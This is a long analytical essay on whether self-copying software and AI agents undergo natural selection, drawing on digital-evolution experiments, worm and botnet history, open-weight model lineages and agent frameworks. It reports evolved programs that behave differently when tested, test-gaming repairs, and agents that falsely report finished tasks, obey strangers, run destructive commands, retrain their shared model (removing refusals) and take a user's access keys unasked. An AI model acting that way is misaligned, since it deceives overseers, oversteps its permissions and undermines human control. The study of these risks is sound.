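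### Programs that behaved differently under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Charles Ofria, who worked on the 2003 experiment, once tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then started rising again.

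The test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when those numbers appeared and to copy quickly the rest of the time, so they seemed unable to copy during the test.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as in the main population. That helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs now randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that earned them extra speed. A program that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow during the test, and the survivors went on to copy faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

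An inspector who deletes whatever fails a test selects for passing the test. This works well if the only way to pass is to lack the unwanted trait. Otherwise, the trait can survive in variants that don't show it during the test. These programs had no motive to hide anything, so evolution can produce concealment without motives. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply that an AI would already have to be selfish before it could hide its selfishness.

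A single inspection also does little to slow a variant that keeps growing. In the earlier example, variant A took about 266 days to reach half the population. Deleting half of A's copies once, at the start, would delay that by 20 days. Ofria's last fix worked because it measured copying directly and continuously in the evolving population. With open-weight agents, copying is the hardest thing to measure because nobody can count the copies.

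Lehman and colleagues collected similar cases from software engineering. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, was used to repair one that sorted numbers badly. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed. In another project, a candidate program deleted the files that held the right answers, and the scoring then gave full marks to that candidate and all its rivals. People fixed these problems by improving the tests, which was easy because they could rerun everything.

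### Copying and problem-solving from random bytes

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, in the machine code of the Z80, a processor found in many home computers of the 1980s. Each round, the system joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program and split it in two again. Any program that copied its own bytes over its partner's would spread. The system also gave each program a polynomial to compute, such as n² + n. Computing it correctly raised the program's chance of running with a partner from 30 percent to as much as 100 percent.

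Both abilities evolved within a million rounds. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the population could solve fewer problems. Compact copiers later replaced them. A compact copier can copy itself with four of its 32 bytes, so a random change to one byte misses the copying code seven times out of eight, and the rest of the program is free for arithmetic. Compact copiers also took over when the researchers set no problems, but more slowly.

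When Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system, so that programs no longer had to copy themselves, the populations solved more of the hard problems. Agents that people copy have the same advantage, but it is probably trivial for a language model, because a coding agent already has most of the skills that copying requires.

Much as in Avida, the programs also needed easier problems nearby to make progress on hard ones. When all 524,288 programs worked on a single problem, they made progress only on the simplest problems, at most 15 of the 32. Populations divided among all 32 did far better, as long as about one in twenty pairings used a partner drawn from the whole population. This kind of exchange is common among open-weight agents, since people constantly reuse each other's tools and instructions.

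In a minority of runs, programs again evolved to behave differently under test. The researchers had penalized programs for running too long while solving their problem, and some evolved to stop early during the test but keep running when paired. They could distinguish the two situations because one storage slot in the processor held the test input, which was rarely zero, but always held zero during pairing. Nobody had intended this difference as a signal. The programs still gave correct answers, so a program that distinguishes a test from normal running isn't always cheating. Heavier penalties made the behavior more common.

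Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, found about one self-copier in every 29 million random 64-byte programs written in another miniature language. With a better mix of instructions, the rate rose to one in 94,000, and drawing programs at random from that mix produced copiers faster than letting programs interact. The first copier therefore arose more from chance and a suitable language than from evolution, though it still needed to interact with other programs to take over.

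### From tiny programs to language models

Ray kept Tierra inside a simulated computer partly because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that people would struggle to eradicate, because they would keep changing. But he also suspected that real machine code could hardly evolve, because it is so "brittle" that almost any random change breaks the program. So he designed a language of 32 instructions that tolerated more errors. The Z80 study suggests that he was a little too pessimistic about real instruction sets, although its simulation was forgiving because a program didn't crash when it used an address outside its memory.

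Language models aren't brittle in this way, since small changes to their weights usually change their behavior only slightly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) relies on this by having a model copy its own weights with small random changes. An agent's tools and scripts are as brittle as other code, but the agent or its owner can edit them sensibly instead of at random.

A bigger difference is that evolving language models takes far more storage, time and money. Tierra's ancestor fits into 50 bytes, while a fairly small language model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. According to *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, a generation of several thousand Avida programs took a few seconds. At three seconds each, 15,873 generations take about 13 hours. For agents that double every 4 days, the same number of generations would take about 174 years. Even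 at a dollar each, trying 12 million variants of a language model would cost $12 million, and the search could still fail, since more than half of the Avida populations never evolved EQU.

Random mutation looks far too slow to give language models complicated new abilities. That slowness matters much less when selection acts on abilities that models already have or that people add on purpose. Variant A needed fewer than 70 doublings to go from 1 copy in 10,000 to half the population.

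Tierra also provides no evidence of how often a program built for other work starts copying itself, because the ancestor program Ray wrote did nothing but copy itself. Tierra's programs got memory and processor time for free, whereas agents run on machines that people own and pay for, and those people can object. Self-copying software was already running on such machines when Ray built Tierra. He wrote in 1991 that computer viruses and worms could copy themselves but, fortunately, could not evolve.

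## Computer worms and botnets: self-copying software at large

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without human help. The earliest worms were meant to be useful. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto wrote five that did chores such as posting announcements, but researchers dropped the idea because a malfunction could have been disastrous. In 1988 Robert Morris released a 99-line program that brought computers across the United States to a standstill. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, calls it the first malicious worm.

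Many later worms built botnets, which are networks of infected machines controlled by an operator. Operators usually use them to flood a website with so much traffic that it fails. No single authority can switch off all the copies, because they run on machines that belong to hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom don't know their machines are infected. Worms provide the longest record of how self-copying software fares on machines whose owners don't want it.

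### Fast growth, then a shortage of machines

Many worms try network addresses at random. At first, nearly every vulnerable machine is still free, so the number of copies grows exponentially. Later, more and more attempts reach machines that already have a copy. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, describe the result as logistic growth. If a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and K is the initial growth rate, then

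da/dt = K × a × (1 − a).

The factor 1 − a is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. When half the vulnerable machines are infected, each copy multiplies at half the original rate, and when 90 percent are infected, it multiplies at a tenth of the original rate. The infected share follows an S-shaped curve over time.

Code Red fits this curve well. On July 19, 2001, it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, doubling about every 37 minutes at first. From these figures, the formula predicts a peak of about 1,700 new infections per minute, and Moore, Shannon and Brown measured slightly over 2,000.

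In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and it takes about 16 doublings to go from one copy to 75,000. The spread slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic had clogged the networks. Many sites began filtering that traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came too late to limit the spread.

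The Slammer worm spread so fast partly because it was only 376 bytes long. A 14-gigabyte language model is about 37 million times larger, so an agent that had to copy its weights to each new machine would spread far more slowly. Administrators would have more time to react if they noticed it.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, followed a similar curve over years instead of hours. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked it in 62 countries. It typically peaked around the end of 2010 and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage each year, which was 37 percent in the median country. At that rate, a botnet loses half its machines in about 18 months and 99 percent of them in almost ten years. Nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years after defenders had cut it off from its creators.

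All these totals are rough. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the botnet at well over 6 million machines in 2010, but such figures depend heavily on how machines are counted. Researchers usually count network addresses, which internet providers keep reassigning. During two weeks in August 2001, about 2 million addresses sent out Code Red, yet no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Worms like these can be detected because they contact strangers' machines all day, so agents that spread more quietly would be even harder to count.

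### Mirai after its code became public

Mirai is the closest precedent for publishing an agent that anyone can modify. It infected cheap devices such as home routers, security cameras and video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a history by the internet-scanning company Censys, Mirai's creators ran a firm that sold Minecraft servers protection against attacks, and used the botnet to launch such attacks themselves. At the end of September 2016, one of them posted the source code on a hackers' forum.

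*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) tracks the botnet from August 2016 to February 2017. It first doubled every 75 minutes and reached 64,500 devices in 20 hours. In September it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. After Mirai's code became public, the total number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 in late November, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February.

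The researchers collected 1,028 samples of Mirai and found 48 different password lists, each aimed at a somewhat different set of devices. They also found 33 groups of control servers that shared no equipment with one another, which suggests many independent operators. Some operators targeted new kinds of devices or made the program harder to analyze. One removed the US Department of Defense from Mirai's list of networks to avoid, and briefly added a way to generate new addresses for the control servers.

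The variants competed directly for devices. Mirai shut down rival malware on any device it entered, including other versions of Mirai, and closed the route it had used to get in. The operators also attacked one another, using Mirai botnets against 47 of the 484 control servers. These traits fit Hendrycks's account, since they help the malware hold on to resources and resist interference. But Mirai's developers had added them before publishing its code, so later variants inherited them.

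Whether better variants won is less clear. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated each botnet's relative size from how often devices at one large American internet provider looked up its control servers. The original botnet dominated in late September and early October, then gave way to newer ones in mid-October. The botnet with the highest peak showed no changes in its program over time. A heavily modified one came third, and another, whose operator kept adding passwords, ranked only 19th of 33.

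One provider gives only a partial view, and a botnet's size also depends on when its operator started, how much effort they put in and how good their servers were. These factors aren't part of the program, so its copies don't inherit them. Under Lewontin's conditions, differences in success that offspring don't inherit can't drive evolution. Such differences probably decided at least some of the competition among Mirai botnets.

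One inherited change clearly did matter. On November 26, a variant appeared that could infect a type of router the original couldn't, and this produced the peak of 600,000 infections. But by December 10, infections had fallen in the European networks where the variant had spread most, which Antonakakis and colleagues attribute to prompt patching.

### Who supplied the variation

People wrote all these changes. The security firm Fortinet concluded that a single author wrote four later variants, Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni, SecurityWeek reported. Griffioen found in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* that malware authors also adopt their competitors' strategies. Useful features therefore moved between lineages, but only when a person copied them.

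People supplied much of the copying as well. Griffioen's study recorded 300 million infection attempts on 7,500 decoy devices and concluded that Mirai and its variants would die out if operators didn't keep seeding new infections. This means the average infected device passed the program on to fewer than one other before dropping out. Restarting a device removed the original Mirai. Mirai could still grow fast in August 2016 because there were many more uninfected devices then and fewer rivals.

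Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By that test, Mirai was partly domesticated, by people whose interests were opposed to everyone else's. A harmful population of open-weight agents can likewise last for years, even if its members can't sustain themselves, as long as a few people keep relaunching it.

A small edit made the Code Red worm spread far faster. The first version, released on July 12, 2001, spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses, and so kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried. A week later, a second version appeared in which each copy generated its own list. *Code-Red Worms*, an archive by CAIDA, the internet research center that tracked the outbreak, describes the two versions as otherwise identical. The second infected 359,000 machines in 14 hours. Nothing suggests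 that the worm produced the change itself.

Code Red also contained an instruction to stop spreading on the 20th of each month. A copy that lost this instruction through a copying error would have faced no competition for the remaining vulnerable machines. Tierra's programs had one error in every 12 to 30 copies, and at that rate 359,000 copies of Code Red would have included at least 12,000 mutants. But computers copy files too accurately to produce many mutants, and most of the infected machines stopped spreading the worm on schedule.

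So worms show strong selection among human designs but hardly any evolution of their own. Even the human designers' work was often unimpressive. *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022), a thesis on how attackers operate, reports "a surprising lack of sophistication and evolution of adversaries". Attackers perhaps had little reason to improve because so many devices were badly secured.

### What shrank these populations

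Patches worked best when nobody had to install them by hand. The router variant of Mirai knocked out service for more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany. The company could update its routers remotely and fixed them quickly. The number of infected devices at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5 percent between September and February, and at the Vietnamese provider VNPT by 90 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues think the network operators probably intervened.

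Patches that owners had to install themselves spread slowly. Microsoft had fixed the flaw that Code Red used more than three weeks before the July outbreak. After the outbreak, Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of the infected machines every day. In the last week of July, when the worm was widely reported and a second outbreak was predicted for August 1, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. The share rose from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm returned. By mid-August, owners had patched 66 percent of the British machines in the sample and 13 percent of the Chinese ones.

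Campaigns to help owners clean their machines did no better. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centers that worked with internet providers to notify people with infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries. In many countries the worm declined more slowly than the share of people using the vulnerable versions of Windows, so its victims were replacing their computers later than other people. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again.

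Taking over the control servers made the Conficker botnet much less dangerous but not much smaller. From early 2009, a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked the internet addresses where infected machines looked for orders. The group made mistakes twice in March, and each time the attackers updated some of the machines. The new version checked up to 50,000 possible addresses a day instead of 250. The group still kept the attackers from controlling most of the botnet, which then sat idle on millions of machines. Conficker was already in decline when police arrested people connected with it in 2011.

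The newest evidence comes from Mirai's descendants. Tsvetkova (2026) reported in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* that the United States, Germany and Canada seized the infrastructure of four botnets (Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad) in March 2026. The four had infected more than 3 million devices. Only 9 percent of Aisuru's known control servers stayed active, but Censys found that within four months the number of known servers was more than twice what it had been before the operation. That count relies on a public database of servers reported by volunteers, so it is a more reliable guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

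According to the network company Nokia, which took part in the operation, Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets, and the number of devices used in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Record-breaking attacks became rarer, however. Removing the dominant operator had left the vulnerable devices in place, so smaller operators could compete for them. Owners can't repair many of these devices. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines running Boa, a web server program that its developers abandoned in 2005.

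Seizures would probably do less against AI agents. An ordinary botnet is useless to its operator once it stops receiving orders, which is why cutting off Conficker helped so much. An agent that runs on open weights carries its own instructions and abilities, so it can keep working without an operator. But it needs a powerful computer, and the owner of an expensive server is more likely to notice a stranger's program than the owner of a router is.

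### Whether decades of worms should reassure anyone

Boudry finds this history reassuring. A reader had asked him how feral software could get, given that every processor has an owner who wants to use it for something else. He answered that viruses and worms amount to a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s. They have been "constantly mutating" in that time, with billions of machines to attack, and have come nowhere near taking over the internet.

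The record supports much of this. None of these worms kept growing for long, even though skilled people worked to help them spread. Each ran out of vulnerable machines, congested the network it relied on, or lost machines to patches and rivals. Defenders never eradicated the larger ones, but society kept functioning. If AI agents have to break into other people's machines to spread, they will face the same obstacles and a security industry with decades of practice.

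Some of the good fortune, however, was due to the attackers' choices. Slammer, the fastest worm, contained no code meant to do damage, yet it disrupted cash machines, airline flights and elections by clogging networks. Moore, Paxson and colleagues warned that the effects would likely have been far more severe if it had carried a destructive payload. This history is therefore weak evidence that defenses would have held against such a worm.

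The natural experiment also didn't test what Boudry needs it to test. He and Friederich wrote in their own paper that most computer viruses have no source of variation. The "mutating" viruses he mentions mostly scramble their appearance so that antivirus programs won't recognize them, but still do exactly the same things. If worms barely evolve, their failure to take over is weak evidence about software that could evolve.

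Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population survives because a variant arises that withstands whatever is killing it. Conficker is the clearest case of a worm that declined without such a rescue. After its creators lost control, millions of copies kept running for years while owners slowly cleaned or replaced their machines. Conficker had a large population and plenty of time, but it kept shrinking because it had no way to produce such a variant. Mirai had something like a rescue in November 2016, when its numbers doubled because a person had modified it to infect another kind of router.

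A capable AI agent might do that person's job. It can read documentation for a system it has never seen, notice why an attempt failed and rewrite its own tools. If it passed the new tools to its copies, a population under attack could adapt without waiting for a human programmer. This is a serious reply to Boudry, though it is based on what agents could do rather than on something that has happened. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and we can't tell from the worm record which side would gain more.

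Early malware that uses language models has only some of what natural selection requires. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence researchers described PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine. It used a language model to write commands but didn't change its own code. The researchers also described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program. One version was supposed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its entire code every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to other drives, so its copies could have inherited the rewritten code. But the rewriting was meant to disguise the program, and nothing in it checked whether a new version spread better than the old one. Google found that PROMPTFLUX was still being tested and couldn't break into a victim's network.

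PROMPTFLUX also depended on a model whose developer could block the malware's access. Running an open-weight model on the infected machine would remove that weakness, but most of the routers and cameras that Mirai infected are not powerful enough to run one.

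## Families of open-weight models and agents in use today

Most copying of AI models is open and legal, and malware probably accounts for very little of it. Much of the copying happens on Hugging Face, a website where people download models and share their own or modified versions. Someone who uploads a modified model can record which model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these records for 1.86 million models and used them to rebuild family trees.

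### Family trees and family resemblance

The records list four ways of making a new model from an old one: fine-tuning it, training an adapter for it, merging it with other models, and quantizing it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. Laufer and colleagues drew an arrow from each parent model to each of its children. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own. The longest lines of descent on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

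To measure how similar two models were, the researchers compared their tags, the short labels that give a model's task, license, languages and so on. They turned each model's tags into a list of word counts, giving rarer words more weight, and calculated

similarity = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|),

where v and w are the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Relatives scored well above random pairs. But two fine-tunes of the same model resembled each other more than either resembled its parent.

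Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed 10 of its parent's 100 tags at random, it would differ from its parent in 10 tags and from its sibling in almost 20. Laufer and colleagues concluded that the models change quickly and in a consistent direction, so siblings differ from their parent in similar ways.

Fine-tuning software could explain at least part of this, because it often fills in a model's description automatically. About 30 percent of the modified models have documentation marked as automatically generated. Two people who use the same software would get similar tags even if they trained their models to do very different things. The study is good evidence about labels, but it doesn't establish much about how the models behave.

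### Drift is not the same as selection

In 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs of models, the child had a different license from its parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive licenses, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent violation of the parent's terms. Models that supported many languages tended to have children that listed only a few, usually including English. The average parent's documentation was about twice as long as its child's.

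Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits explain these trends. That may be right, but it doesn't make them natural selection. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W.

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring, W is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference in that trait between its offspring and itself. The first term is selection, which occurs when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is change that happens between parent and offspring.

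Suppose half of all models have restrictive licenses and half have permissive ones, every model has two children, and 15 percent of the restrictive models' children switch to permissive licenses. The permissive share rises from 50 to 57.5 percent in one generation without any selection. The drifts that Laufer and colleagues measured are changes of this kind, between parent and child. To find selection, someone would have to show that models with permissive licenses have more descendants than models with restrictive ones.

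The drift in licenses still matters because a license is one of the few ways a developer can restrict what people do with published weights. Many of these restrictions disappear within a few generations of derived models.

Fine-tuning seldom produces larger changes. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same data to study how language models came to handle images. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, only 50 produced a model labeled as handling images. Among fine-tuned models that could handle images, 94.5 percent had a parent that could too. About 60 percent of all image-capable models had no recorded parent. Many of these probably reuse parts of a text model, but their developers added the new ability in one large step. These findings fit Boudry and Friederich's point that AI changes in jumps, and suggest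 that users' small modifications alone would rarely give a lineage a complicated new ability.

### Counting offspring

Nobody knows how many copies of any open-weight model are running, so researchers count downloads or modified versions. Downloads are a poor measure of use because a company can download a model once and run it on a thousand servers, while automated software may download a model repeatedly without using it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) mentions a popular program that downloads an old model whenever its developers run their routine tests. A fine-tuned version is better evidence that somebody chose the original, but it counts as offspring for natural selection only if somebody runs or copies it.

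Downloads and fine-tunes are both concentrated in a small share of models. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and found that 2,875 models, or about one in 650 on the site, received 49.6 percent of downloads between 2020 and August 2025. Among image-capable models, Cebrian found that three parent models accounted for 48.9 percent of the fine-tunes that kept that ability.

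People now make more new versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, than of any other family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted new versions of about 1,500 leading language models, leaving out compressed re-uploads and versions with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of the new versions rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama models fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent.

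If we treat these shares as shares of a population, Qwen's odds against all other families grew about 220-fold in 25 months. This gives a growth advantage s of about 0.007 per day, which is fast for an industry but only a fifth of variant A's in the earlier example and about a fortieth of Omicron's over Delta. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to pick the best model available.

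The figure for Qwen measures the success of a company's product line, not of a single variant that outcompeted its rivals. Alibaba has released more than 460 models, and each major release gave people a new starting point. Much of Qwen's success therefore comes from the work of Alibaba's engineers rather than from selection among the copies.

Counts of Qwen derivatives differ by source. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, 2.6 times the number for Meta's models. According to the same report, people added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year.

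That steady rate of about 195 new models a day doesn't look like exponential growth. The family grew by more than a third over those months, so if each model had kept producing offspring at the same rate, the daily number should have risen by as much. The number of people who want to fine-tune Qwen seems to limit its growth more than the number of Qwen models does.

### Versions that no longer refuse

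Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some harmful requests, and other people make versions with that training undone. These uncensored versions are the clearest case of users selecting for a trait that the developers tried to prevent. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) identified 3,471 of them uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies.

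Reproduction was very uneven. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed copies, or roughly nine each, while other producers' originals averaged about two. The originals and the copies mostly came from different people. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, but three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies.

Those copies make a model harder to remove, since deleting the original leaves versions in other accounts, on other sites and on private computers. But when many copies are concentrated in one account, they can all disappear from a site at once. One account with 936 of the compressed copies, 11 percent of the total, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

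Models with refusals removed have not become dominant. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) made an earlier count of 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models, or under 2 percent. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, but the whole site was also growing quickly. Their small share supports Boudry's argument that varied preferences make it harder for one type to win. To find out whether removing refusals helps a model spread, researchers would need to compare these versions with otherwise similar models that still refuse.

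Convenience seems to matter at least as much as the trait. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The Dolphin family powered 30 percent of the applications. 10a Labs attributes its popularity mainly to Ollama, a program for running models at home, which makes Dolphin available with a single command. New applications also began to multiply months before a new tool made the models much easier to produce. Whoever decides which models are easy to install therefore strongly influences which ones spread, much as Tierra's scheduler influenced the length of programs.

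### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), separate text files hold the agent's operating rules, its personality and limits, and the facts it should remember. OpenClaw gives these files to the model at every step, so anyone who edits them changes the agent's behavior without altering the model's weights.

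In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where agents post and people can only watch. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. That number is a poor estimate of the population because it counts registrations rather than running agents.

The agents' activity on Moltbook was also less spontaneous than it looked. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that after an owner installed a Moltbook add-on, the agent downloaded an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it step by step, checking the site and perhaps posting. Moltbook's operators could change the behavior of all these agents by editing that file. When thousands of agents behave alike because they read the same file, their similarity isn't evidence of common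 descent.

These agents vary a lot, but there is little sign that they reproduce. A new owner normally starts from OpenClaw's standard files, not from a successful agent's memories, which are stored on someone else's private machine. Agents with popular posts received votes from other agents but were not copied. Many of the agents also ran on closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose developers can cut off access, so the population could be at least partly halted.

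Habits can still pass between agents that have no common ancestor. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks working with a group of agents and trying to make them fail. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Agents also obeyed strangers, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit, and several reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. These behaviors arose without generations of selection, but if an owner believes a false report and copies that agent's files for a colleague, the copy includes the instructions and memories that led to the report.

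### Agents that must pay to keep running

In early 2026, Conway Research, a project led by Sigil Wen, published software for agents that must earn money to keep running. Each agent, which the project calls an automaton, has a cryptocurrency wallet and rents its own computer. According to the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless, an automaton regularly checks its balance, spends less when money runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. TBPN Digest (2026) adds that an automaton can edit its own code and checks GitHub for updates.

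Automatons are designed so that their survival depends on their resources, as the argument for selection requires. An automaton that earns more than it spends keeps running, whether it earns the money by building useful websites or by swindling people. If it copied its edited code and notes into new automatons, and some of these edits raised earnings, all the conditions for natural selection would hold.

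The automaton's design is much better documented than its success. Sigil describes it as self-replicating and needing no human operator. But Sigil also reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the service that rents computers to the agents, and invites people to submit improvements to the code. So people still supply much of the hardware and the variation. If many automatons install the same update from GitHub, they become more alike even though none has outcompeted the others.

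*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post by Tiphis, is one of the few accounts of an automaton's life. The narrator, an agent called Fortune Cat, describes paying for its own computing for more than 230 hours, or almost ten days. A person could have written the post or told an agent to write it. Even if it is genuine, it may not be typical, because automatons that ran out of money on their first day would be less likely to publish advice on survival. Estimating how strong selection is would require records of how many automatons started, how long each lasted, how much money their owners gave them and how many copies each made.

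### An agent that replaced its own model

People can give an OpenClaw agent a different model while keeping its personality and memory files. In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular reported that an agent had made this kind of change itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment in which one instance of an open-weight model ran a coding agent and another instance of the same model ran an application that translated plain English into an invented query language. At first the application got none of its test questions right.

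The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and installed the new version. The new version replaced the model behind both the application and every future instance of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning if they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely if there was an obvious fix in the application's code. They sometimes failed to complete the replacement. The agents had everything they needed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen elsewhere, but it shows that an agent can change what its successors inherit while trying to do an ordinary job. Irregular also showed that such retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned, and could store sensitive information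 in the weights that the model later reproduced.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled to a scaffold, so an agent can change either part of itself. The two parts can also have different ancestors, which complicates the idea of heredity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have a note in their memory files about keeping a backup on a second server, and all the owners switch to a different model. All 100 agents keep the note, but the new model may ignore it or be unable to carry it out, and any caution that developers trained into the old model is gone.

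An agent's weights and memory files can form separate lineages, because the weights can be given new instructions and the memory files can be moved to new weights. Each lineage can meet Lewontin's heredity condition, but a behavior that depends on both weights and memory files is heritable only if the two are copied together or the replacement for one works much like the original.

Replacing a shared model can also spread a trait without selection. If a thousand agents use the same weights and one of them installs a new version, a trait that none of them had can appear in all of them at the next restart, even though no agent has left more copies than any other. In Price's equation, the whole change is in the second term. A safety team that watched only for variants that multiply quickly would miss it.

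Agents sometimes switch models in less elaborate ways. *Rifling the drawers* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a user who complained that an agent had found the user's access keys for OpenAI and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and started using them instead of the user's OpenAI and Anthropic subscriptions. The user couldn't find a way to turn the keys off. This is one person's account, but it shows how an agent might change both its underlying model and its source of computing power without anyone asking it to.

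### How much copying people still choose

The model families on Hugging Face clearly meet Lewontin's conditions of variation and heredity, but it is less clear that they meet his condition of differential fitness. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) says that model lineages meet it if success in use makes people more likely to copy, keep or build on them. Some families leave far more descendants than others, probably in part because they perform better. But Alibaba's frequent releases and Ollama's menu of models probably also contribute, and copies don't inherit those. For user-run and self-funding agents, there is good evidence of variation and patchy evidence of inheritance, but the claim that inherited differences affect how many copies an agent leaves is still mostly conjecture.

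People make nearly all the copies in these records, or write the software that makes them, so the model families count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test.

But a person who sets up copying doesn't always choose what gets copied. One of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies of refusal-free models belongs to a student whose system has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Only 364 of them were refusal-free, and 10a Labs describes them as incidental. A harmful trait could spread through a system like this without anyone wanting it to, as long as models with the trait could still be converted.

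Agents have also started to choose some of the models for their users' projects, which users once did themselves. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, mentions coding agents as an emerging source of traffic to the site. If many agents share the same preferences because they run on the same few models, those preferences could influence which families grow.

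## Experiments that bred language models and agents

Researchers have also bred small language models in the laboratory, where they can record every reproduction. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested several ways for a language model to reproduce. He points out that a model that copies its own weight file can't evolve, because the copy is perfect. Selection could still favor one such lineage over another, as with variants A and B in the earlier example, but neither lineage would produce anything new. The method of copying therefore determines whether a lineage can evolve and which parts of it can change.

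### Models grown from a string of code

Most of the experiments used models small enough to train from scratch in every generation, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. When prompted with "Let there be life!", a model outputs a string that serves as its genome. A surrounding program, called the box, runs this string as Python code. The code builds a new model with random weights and trains it to output the same string. The box then prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats.

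The mutations are writing errors, which occur because a language model picks each character at random, according to learned probabilities, and occasionally picks a wrong one. The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 were all broken, because nearly any random change breaks a program. But when Hintze added comments to the genome, which Python ignores, one mutant passed a misspelled comment on to all 20 of its offspring, which showed that variation could be inherited.

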